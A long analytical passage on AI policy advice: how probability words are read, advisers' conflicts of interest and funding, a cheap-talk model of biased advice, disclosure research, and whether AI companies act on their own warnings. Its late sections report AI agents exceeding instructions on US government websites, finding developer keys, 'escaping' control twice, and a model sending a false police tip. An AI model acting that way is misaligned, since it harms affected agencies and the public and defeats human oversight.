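Experts who would rather not give a number often use a word like "likely". The IPCC uses the following scale, along with a few other terms, to tie such words to numbers.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

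The authors rate their confidence separately from likelihood, on a scale from very low to very high, based on the evidence and how well it agrees. AI experts could also state both likelihood and confidence. Irving might then have written that extinction was about as likely as not, but that he had low confidence in this estimate, and few readers would have mistaken it for a measurement.

Readers tend to interpret the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than the panel intends. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probabilities they conveyed. The panel defines "very likely" as at least 90% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%, but the volunteers gave lower figures for the first and higher figures for the second, even when they had the definitions in front of them. Their opinions about climate change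 also affected their answers. Their answers were closer to the definitions when the sentence itself included the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu and colleagues later found the same in 24 countries and 17 languages. A scientist who calls an AI disaster "very unlikely" without giving a number may therefore alarm people more than intended.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), by Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser, tested whether using numbers makes national security professionals overconfident. Those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than those who received words, and more willing to gather further information. But when the professionals made their own estimates, using numbers made them more overconfident. This gives officials some reason to ask for numerical probabilities, while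 being careful with their own numerical estimates.

Many experts leave out the margin of error because they fear that admitting doubt will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, migration and global warming. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others read in words that the true value might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

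An expert who gives a range of 1% to 50% for the chance of human extinction admits much more uncertainty than one who gives a range around an unemployment figure. The participants also didn't hear a rival expert say that such a wide range proved nobody knew anything, but a legislator at a hearing on AI probably would.

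## Declaring money and ties

Legislators who can't judge between rival forecasts often ask who pays the forecasters. Critics of AI warnings have made two different charges, which politicians tend to treat as one. One is that rich donors with unusual beliefs have placed their own people inside government. The other is that AI companies call their products dangerous because they want rules that would hurt competitors.

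In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called alliances of this kind "bootleggers and Baptists". Both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the American South, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because they could then sell their own. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to AI, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and chief executives as the bootleggers. His firm invests in AI start-ups, so he had a stake in the argument too. A company's accounts can help an official work out whether it would profit from a rule, but they are much less help with a donor who sincerely fears AI and expects no profit.

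### Horizon and RAND

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarised in Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Three senators leading the Senate's work on AI, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain companies immediately.

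The fellows came through the Horizon Institute, and most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By then Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on AI risk, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023). It disclosed its support for the fellowship, which at first carried its name. Its grant record lists $2,869,940 for the 2022 class, awarded in January 2022, but a visitor who met a fellow in a senator's office had no particular reason to look for that page. Other groups disclosed less. Matsakis found that the AI Policy Institute, which had already met two dozen lawmakers, had started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance.

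Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied to the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the start, that Horizon took no policy positions, and that it refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Offices chose their own fellows and decided what they worked on. Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, well below what AI companies pay, so few people would have joined for the money.

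These answers address the concern that donors instruct fellows better than the concern that fellows are selected for their views. A donor doesn't need to instruct a fellow who already agrees, and people worried about AI are probably more likely to apply. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology. The evidence on fellows' views is mixed, and most of it comes from a critical article in the Washington Examiner, a conservative paper, titled *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It reported that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow, had introduced a bill on the export of advanced chips, a cause many effective altruists support. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.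 But the paper also found fellows who had published essays against apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation.

Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon needed a wide range of funders. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which collects data from tax filings, lists about $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. About 39% came from Good Ventures, the foundation run by Moskovitz and Tuna. About 59% came through organisations that run donor-advised funds, in which a donor pays into an account and recommends grants from it. The filings name these organisations but not the donors, so outsiders can't tell whether Horizon gained a wider range of funders or the same few people gave through different accounts. Horizon could clear this up by naming its large donors, with their permission.

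In December 2023, a second Politico report found that RAND had helped write the reporting requirements in President Biden's executive order on AI, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, the month Biden signed the order. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend the money as he chose. RAND's spokesman replied that its job is to research important subjects and share the results.

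Senator Ted Cruz raised the matter in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He put Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND in 2023 at $16 million, and pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress. He also listed Matheny's seats on Horizon's board and on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic. Cruz went too far when he called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies. His information about the trust was also out of date, because Matheny had left it in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. But Matheny was a trustee while RAND was advising on the order. Trustees own no shares in Anthropic, so he stood to gain no money, but he had a duty to a company the order would regulate.

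The match between the six recommendations and the order is weak evidence that money bought the text. The RAND official had made the recommendations in public testimony six weeks before the order, and the White House could have copied them because it found them sensible. Matheny had also worked in the White House, which may have given RAND more access than any grant.

Besides funding think tanks, Open Philanthropy had financial and personal ties to AI companies. It committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and disclosed on the grant page that its co-founder Holden Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic, and Moskovitz invested in it. These ties gave critics some grounds for complaining that the fellows served the leading companies. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered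 that rules for the most advanced models would burden those companies and help smaller ones. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought that limits on who may do risky work would have the opposite effect.

Opponents of regulation also have plenty of money. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times the grant for that year's fellows. The comparison is loose because the lobbying also covered other subjects, such as tax and antitrust. A fellow who works in a senator's office every day may also have more influence than a lobbyist who visits twice a year. Fellows also don't have to register and file reports, as lobbyists do.

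By September 2026 the charge had become much broader. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes such attacks as a way to discredit worry about AI before it leads to laws. An official has good reason to ask whether an adviser belongs to a movement with strong views on AI, but the answer doesn't show whether the warning is true.

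### Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks had a simpler conflict of interest, because he owned part of Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded. He runs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom later vetoed. He testified for the bill before a legislative committee on 2 July 2024. Gray Swan launched publicly two weeks later and announced products for testing and securing AI models, so legislators could not have looked up those products before they heard him.

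Pirate Wires (2024), a technology publication, raised the conflict of interest on 19 July. The bill required large developers to hire outside auditors, and Gray Swan's tools looked well placed to produce the data those auditors would need. Hendrycks replied that Gray Swan did not plan to sell audits. He said the audits would be like an accountant's and would check whether a company had done what it promised, not whether its tests were any good. Pirate Wires objected that developers would still have to buy testing tools from somebody. It also had to correct its claim that a new state agency would choose the auditors, which had made the scheme sound more rigged than it was.

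On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that it took no position on the bill and would never become a compliance auditor. It also said Hendrycks would give up all his shares "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, put the value of the shares at about $20 million, a rough figure because the company had just launched and nobody could trade its shares freely. Hendrycks also advises Musk's company xAI, and told TIME that he takes a salary of $1 a year and no shares there for the same reason.

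The critics were right that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest. Even if Gray Swan never sold an audit, a law that makes developers worry about safety should increase demand for safety products. The critics had much less evidence that he backed the bill to make money. He had been warning about AI for years before he had anything to sell, and when he had to choose between his shares and his campaign, he gave up the shares. His mistake was to testify before he had declared the stake or given it up. If he had done either first, his opponents would have had little to write about.

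### Companies that ask for rules

Ted Cruz, by then chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, made the charge against companies most directly, telling Raw Story (*'I'm not buying it'*, 2026) that he had heard "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking" from giant companies that wanted government to lock in their dominance. Senator Rick Scott recalled businesses asking him for regulation when he was governor of Florida, and took this to mean they did not want competition. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether AI companies were creating demand for security products they would later sell.

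David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had made a similar accusation a year earlier. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" and blamed it for state rules that hurt start-ups. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration on many subjects. Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei published a long rebuttal and that the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys". Hoffman mentioned that his firm had invested in Anthropic, so readers could discount his praise. Sacks was also a venture capitalist, and he held his post under ethics waivers because of his investments.

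In the same week, Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, also questioned the motives of safety nonprofits. According to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025), they alleged that some of these groups served themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. The groups called this intimidation. Kwon's complaint counts against the theory that the whole industry promotes fear, because his company was attacking people who spread it.

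Rules can protect big companies. Suppose every developer has to pay $5 million a year for an audit. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half the revenue of one that takes in $10 million. The protection mostly disappears if the rule exempts small developers. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so they don't apply to Sacks's start-ups. A licence that every developer needs before releasing a model would fit Cruz's charge much better. An official can test the charge by reading the thresholds in a bill and asking whether a company that supports the bill tried to lower them.

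The companies' behaviour also only partly fits the charge. If safety rules reliably protected the leaders, all the leaders should want them, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asks for federal rules and funds politicians who support them. Earle (2026) reports in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some lawmakers see this as a power grab. Anthropic's opponents, funded partly by OpenAI's president, spend on a similar scale to keep rules light. Anthropic has also lost favour with an administration that buys AI and can hurt the company in other ways. The spending alone doesn't show whether Anthropic accepted this to gain an advantage over rivals or because it believes the rules are needed.

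Wimbish and Dayen (2026) offered a different explanation in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, an article in the left-leaning magazine the American Prospect. They argued that OpenAI and Anthropic invest enormous sums, and that a slowdown would let the companies spend less without admitting that they were short of money. They also objected to Amodei's proposal to let the biggest companies coordinate a slower pace, which they treated as a step towards a cartel. Competition authorities have good reason to worry about that, whatever his motives. The financial explanation is weaker, because a company short of cash usually wants to sell shares quickly. Altman put off OpenAI's stock market listing that month because of the safety concerns, though he may also have feared a low price.

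Nitzberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* that Anthropic's shares, by then publicly traded, rose sharply on 30 November, the day Amodei shared an essay calling for federal rules. Investors may have expected the rules to help Anthropic, or may have been reacting to other news. To tell which, an economist would compare the rise with how the overall market and the shares of rival AI companies moved that day. If Anthropic's shares rose and its rivals' shares fell after several such announcements, Cruz would have real evidence.

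Employees who own shares in their company also have a conflict of interest, but its direction depends on the policy they support. A researcher who owns shares and calls for a ban on the company's main product is arguing against their own financial interest. Coxon, for instance, still owned shares in OpenAI, which a ban on superintelligence would presumably make less valuable. A shareholder who calls for a licence that only large companies could afford may instead stand to gain. In October 2025 OpenAI's current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares, and anyone who sold before speaking out risked less than someone who still held everything. Officials should therefore ask what an adviser has sold recently as well as what they own now.

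### How bias destroys information

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that an adviser's bias can make the advice useless to an official, even if the official knows exactly how large the bias is and the adviser deceives no one.

In the standard version of their model, the true danger is a number *t* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the adviser knows *t*. The official wants rules whose strictness equals *t*. The adviser wants them slightly stricter, at *t* + *b*, where *b* is the bias. Each of them loses the square of the distance between the actual rules and the ones they want. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the official can't check it.

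The official can't trust exact reports, because the adviser would add *b* to every report if the official believed them. If the official then subtracted *b*, the adviser would add more. The official can believe only rough messages, such as "the danger is low" or "the danger is high", each covering a range of values. For each message, the official chooses the midpoint of its range.

The limit on the number of messages comes from the adviser's choice at the border between two ranges. Call the border *a*, the length of the range below it *L*₁ and the length of the range above it *L*₂. The two midpoints are *a* − *L*₁/2 and *a* + *L*₂/2. An adviser who knows that the danger is exactly *a* must find the two messages equally good, or they would shift the border by using one of them more often. The rules this adviser wants, *a* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the midpoints:

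*a* + *b* = *a* + (*L*₂ − *L*₁)/4, so *L*₂ = *L*₁ + 4*b*.

Each range is 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *N* ranges, the lengths have to add up to 1:

*N* × *L*₁ + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

Since *L*₁ must be greater than zero, 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* must be less than 1. The table gives the largest number of messages for three levels of bias. The last column shows how much the advice reduces the official's average squared error, compared with no advice.

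| Bias *b* | Messages | Ranges of danger the official can tell apart | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0–0.04, 0.04–0.16, 0.16–0.36, 0.36–0.64, 0.64–1 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 63% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0–1 | 0% |

The adviser can send two different messages only if 2 × 2 × 1 × the bias is less than 1. With a bias of 0.25 it equals 1, so the adviser sends the same message whatever the danger is, and the official learns nothing. This also hurts the adviser, because the official makes the same rules for a trivial danger as for a severe one.

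The ranges get longer as the danger rises. An official therefore learns much more when a campaigner for strict rules says that a risk is small than when the same campaigner says that it is huge. The reverse is true of a company that wants weak rules, so the official learns more when it admits a serious danger. The bias in the model doesn't have to be financial. Caring more than the official does about the distant future has the same effect, and it wouldn't appear on an adviser's financial disclosure form.

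The model assumes that advisers can claim anything without penalty and that nobody can check what they say. The result is very different when an adviser has evidence that can be withheld but not forged, as Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981. A campaigner might have a certified test result, on a scale from 1 for harmless to 10 for very dangerous, and can show it or keep quiet. A campaigner with a 10 will show it. Silence then means 9 at most, so a campaigner with a 9 will show it too, and so on down the scale. Only a campaigner with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing the result, so the official can infer the result even from silence. This inference fails if the official doesn't know whether a test took place, or if the adviser may have a legitimate reason to keep the result secret. A public register of tests would help with the first problem, and confidential inspection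 with the second.

An adviser with no such evidence can send a costly signal, an act whose cost an insincere person would not accept. Suppose a law would raise the value of someone's shares from $20 million to $25 million. A person who supported the law only for the extra $5 million would not give up the shares to promote it. Hendrycks made that motive very hard to believe when he gave up his stake. He no longer had a financial reason to exaggerate, even if, as a cynic could say, he acted only because critics had found out and he valued his reputation more than the money. He kept his convictions and his career in AI safety, so some bias remained.

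### Experiments on disclosure

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the official knows the adviser's bias and allows for it perfectly, but real people do this badly. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested how well people do it in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by asking students to estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance, while their advisers could examine it closely and send them a written suggestion.

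Advisers who were paid more if the estimate was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who were paid more if it was high suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about the conflict, and about $24 when they did. The estimators discounted the advice after disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their average estimate rose from about $17 to about $18, and they earned less while their advisers earned more.

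Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerated to compensate because they expected people to discount their advice. The advisers may also have felt free to exaggerate because the estimators had been warned of the conflict. The experiment can't settle how AI experts would behave, since the students were strangers estimating the value of coins, while an expert who exaggerates to a Senate committee may have to face the same committee the next year. The result still counts against the idea that an adviser who has declared a conflict needs no further checking.

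Disclosure can also pressure the person who hears it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but were more inclined to follow it, partly because refusing would have seemed like an accusation. They felt less pressure when someone else disclosed the conflict or when they could decide in private. A legislator would therefore do better to read an adviser's declaration before a meeting than to hear it during one.

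Listeners can also discount research too heavily because of who funded it. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and in who had paid for them. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded the trial, even if the trial was rigorous. An official who dismissed a careful safety test because Open Philanthropy or Anthropic paid for it would be making the same mistake.

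Disclosure works best when advisers can still avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (*Nothing to Declare*, 2014) found that advisers who knew they would have to disclose a conflicting payment often turned it down, and then gave better advice. If California's legislature had required witnesses to declare their shares, Hendrycks might well have given up his before he testified.

### The Lancet letter on the origin of Covid-19

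On 19 February 2020 the medical journal The Lancet published a letter from 27 scientists in support of colleagues in China. The signatories condemned "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin" and declared no competing interests. Nobody had yet properly investigated whether the virus might have escaped from a laboratory.

One signatory, Peter Daszak, was president of EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied viruses in wild animals. EcoHealth had passed roughly $600,000 of American government money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology for work on bat coronaviruses. If the virus had come from that institute, Daszak's organisation might have shared the blame. In November 2020 the campaign group US Right to Know published emails, obtained under freedom of information law, showing that Daszak had drafted the letter and had wanted to keep it from looking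 like the work of one organisation.

The Lancet invited all 27 signatories to reconsider their declarations and published an addendum on 21 June 2021, sixteen months after the letter. In it, Daszak described at length EcoHealth's research in China and the government grants that funded it. None of this shows that the virus came from a laboratory. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about its origin, and many virologists with no connection to Wuhan think a natural origin is more likely. But the letter's original readers thought it was a neutral verdict when an interested party had written it, and they might have read it quite differently if a sentence at the end had disclosed that interest.

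In July 2023 a House subcommittee questioned two virologists about a different 2020 paper that argued against a laboratory origin, and Republicans suggested that government funders had influenced it. In May 2024 members of both parties attacked Daszak at a hearing of the same subcommittee. The health department suspended EcoHealth's funding that month and in January 2025 barred it and Daszak from federal money for five years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous experiments that make pathogens more harmful.

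The department barred EcoHealth for failing to monitor and report properly on the work in Wuhan, not for the letter, and Republicans had many other grievances about the pandemic. But the missing declaration gave them a documented example to use against virologists who had never signed the letter. The AI field could suffer in the same way, since officials and journalists already treat its members as one group. The 2023 statement on extinction listed signatories' employers beside their names, so readers could see which of them ran AI companies, but it did not list their shares or grants.

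### What to ask an adviser to declare

The US House already requires witnesses from outside government to declare federal grants and payments from foreign governments that relate to a hearing. It does not require them to name private donors, which leaves out most of the money in AI safety. A committee could add its own form, send it to supporters and opponents of a bill alike, and have its staff circulate the answers before anyone testifies. The questions could cover:

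- Everyone who provided more than 5% of the adviser's pay or their employer's budget in the past three years, including the people behind donor-advised funds.
- Shares, options and unvested stock in any AI company, including a partner's, with sales in the past year and any planned.
- Unpaid seats on boards, trusts and advisory bodies.
- Marriages and other close personal ties to people who run AI companies or fund the adviser's work.
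- Products or services, such as audits, that the adviser or their employer could sell if the proposal became law.
- Jobs at AI companies in the past three years, and any offer or right to return.
- Agreements that limit what the adviser may say about a former employer.
- Who drafted the testimony, open letter or bill, if it was someone other than the people who signed it.
- What the adviser publicly said about the same policy before the present funding began.

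## Acting in line with the warning

A declaration form shows what an adviser owns, but not whether the adviser acts as if they believe the warning. Senator Rick Scott thought the AI companies were plainly not acting as if they believed it. In September 2026 he told Raw Story that anyone with a family "shouldn't be building something that's going to kill your family".

The objection is powerful because people can make it without knowing anything about AI. An engineer who thought a bridge had a one-in-ten chance of collapsing would not drive their children across it, and would be unlikely to keep building it for a salary. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, thinks the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years is higher than one in ten. By Scott's reasoning, people in that position either don't mean what they say or are willing to gamble with other people's lives, and an official has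 little reason to take their safety advice in either case. Politicians on the left have made a similar complaint. In a letter of 10 August, Bernie Sanders told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that almost every day brought a new story about their companies losing control of AI (Senator Sanders's office, 2026).

Scott's argument is about sincerity, so it can't show that AI is safe. A doctor who smokes may still be right about lung cancer. The argument also doesn't apply to university researchers and nonprofit campaigners who don't build models.

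### Why the companies say they build it

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that because many companies and countries can build powerful AI, the danger depends on how carefully they do it, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks a careful company can reduce the danger by setting an example, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He admits that a company has more influence when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the whole field.

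The answer works only if the careful company lowers the risk by having its methods copied more than it raises the risk by adding competition, and nobody has measured either effect. For example, if the chance of catastrophe would be 10% without the company, and other companies copying its methods cut that by a fifth, the chance would fall to 8%. If the extra competition then made everyone hurry and raised the risk by a third, the chance would rise to about 10.7%, which is higher than it would be without the company.

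There is some evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety policies. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its safeguards to its models' abilities. OpenAI published a similar policy in December, and Google DeepMind did so the next May. But the British government had asked the leading companies for such policies before its summit that November, so Anthropic's example may not have been the reason. There is better evidence that the argument for building AI more responsibly than others leads people to start rival companies. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought they could be more careful.

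Physicists once reasoned the same way. In 1939 Leo Szilard, who feared a German atomic bomb, helped write the letter that told President Roosevelt that America might be able to build one. Joseph Rotblat joined the bomb project for the same reason, and left Los Alamos in late 1944 when he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb. Nearly all his colleagues stayed. An official could ask an AI company what it would have to learn to leave the race. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but outsiders cannot tell when a company believes this.

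### Experiments on practising what one preaches

Climate scientists who fly to conferences face a milder version of Scott's objection. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber tested its effect in *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (2016). They asked Americans online to read about a climate researcher who advised the public to use less energy, and varied the description of the researcher's own energy use. Readers found a researcher with a large carbon footprint less credible and were less inclined to follow the advice.

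In a second set of experiments, published in 2019, a researcher's large carbon footprint also reduced readers' support for the public policies that the researcher recommended. This result is more worrying for experts who advise governments, because the case for a policy such as a carbon tax doesn't depend on how much energy the researcher uses. However, researchers who had since cut their energy use lost much less credibility.

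People seem to react this way outside experiments too. Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018) studied a campaign to sell solar panels in 58 Connecticut towns. Local organisers who had themselves installed panels through the campaign recruited about 63% more households than organisers who had not. The study did not randomly assign organisers to install panels, so those who did may have been keener.

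Applying these results to AI takes some guesswork, since no senators took part and the researchers in Attari's experiments were fictional. The effect could well be larger for AI companies, because an engineer at a frontier company is paid to build what the company warns about, while one scientist's flight adds almost nothing to global warming. More encouragingly for these companies, the finding about reform suggests that a company can regain some credibility by changing what it does.

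### Promises kept, weakened and dropped

In July 2023 seven companies made promises to the White House that included testing their models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to copy a model. Others joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting weights, the average was only 17%. The scores were based on what companies had made public, so a company that kept its good security secret would have scored badly.

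Companies have also made promises of their own.

| Company | Promise | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023: to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured on controlling superintelligence | Disbanded the team in May 2024. Fortune's sources said the team never got that share |
| Google | July 2023: to report on the abilities and limits of major new models | Released an experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its first safety report about three weeks later |
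| Anthropic | September 2023: to hold back any model whose dangers exceeded its safeguards | Tightened protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but dropped the unconditional promise in February 2026 |
| Anthropic | September 2026: to give outside evaluators the access of an employee | Had begun working with such evaluators by November 2026 |

Anthropic's 2023 policy was the clearest reply any company had given to Scott, because it set out in advance when Anthropic would stop. TIME reported that under the 2026 version, Anthropic would delay a model only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its leaders said that stopping would help nobody while rivals carried on. OpenAI had already reserved the right in April 2025 to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

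That reasoning isn't absurd, but if every company adopts it, they will all be only as careful as the least careful one. Officials can also test whether a company sincerely believes it can't stop alone. If it does, it should want a law that makes every company stop together, and should not weaken such a law when one is proposed.

The promise about evaluators is easier to check than most. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The evaluators would confirm that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. An official can ask the evaluators whether they may publish without Anthropic's consent and who can end their contract.

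### Pauses and delays

OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September 2026. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. Its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In another they copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI had already halted development once, after the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the security upgrades made then had been insufficient, and that agents had escaped again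 the previous weekend.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October, so it lasted eleven days and began several days before the public heard of it. Stopping an expensive training run costs money, which counts against the theory that the company doesn't care about safety at all. But a company that cared only about lawsuits and angry legislators would probably also have stopped after a second escape. Sacrifices a company makes when nobody outside knows of a problem are better evidence that it cares about safety.

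Anthropic says it has done this. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival.

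Only Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have started, though. A shortage of chips or an unfinished design could cause the same delay, and a company could present that delay as a sacrifice. The embedded evaluators could settle this by comparing the start date with plans Anthropic wrote earlier in the year.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait fourteen days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Reuters compared the fourteen-day wait with the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, as the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*.

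People who share Amodei's fears were unimpressed. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wrote that the inadequacy of the offer almost left him speechless. He calculated that if self-improving AI needed six more generations to become dangerous, the fourteen-day waits would add up to twelve weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers the essay a step in the right direction, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible to make such an agreement more likely.

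Anthropic's position on pausing has been easy to misread. In June it wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *The architecture of a pause*). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) took this as a call for companies to slow down or pause, and pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days earlier. By November Amodei was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable. The two statements are compatible, since someone can want the option to pause without wanting to use it yet. But a legislator who remembered only the headlines would think Anthropic had changed its mind.

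### Telling officials late

A company that believes its own warnings should be quick to report near misses, because governments can't prepare for dangers they don't know about. Administration officials thought Anthropic had failed to do this, and one said, "They were hiding the ball." Amodei joined the other company heads at the White House in late September and did not mention that Anthropic's models had affected government websites. According to Curi, the company told officials on Thursday 8 October and published a blog post the following evening.

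Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies after finishing its reviews. AI companies also complain that the administration has no simple process for reporting incidents. A company has good reason to finish a review before publishing, since first accounts are often wrong, but less reason to wait before telling the agency that runs the website, which could have searched its own records in the meantime. In one July case, reported by Fortune and The Business Times, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

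Curi found regulators unsure whether the companies regularly released bad news on Friday nights on purpose or because their staff were inexperienced. A fixed deadline such as New York's 72 hours would make the motive matter less, although a company could still dispute whether a false tip counts as a critical safety incident.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than fifty people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping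 its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would check the models, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

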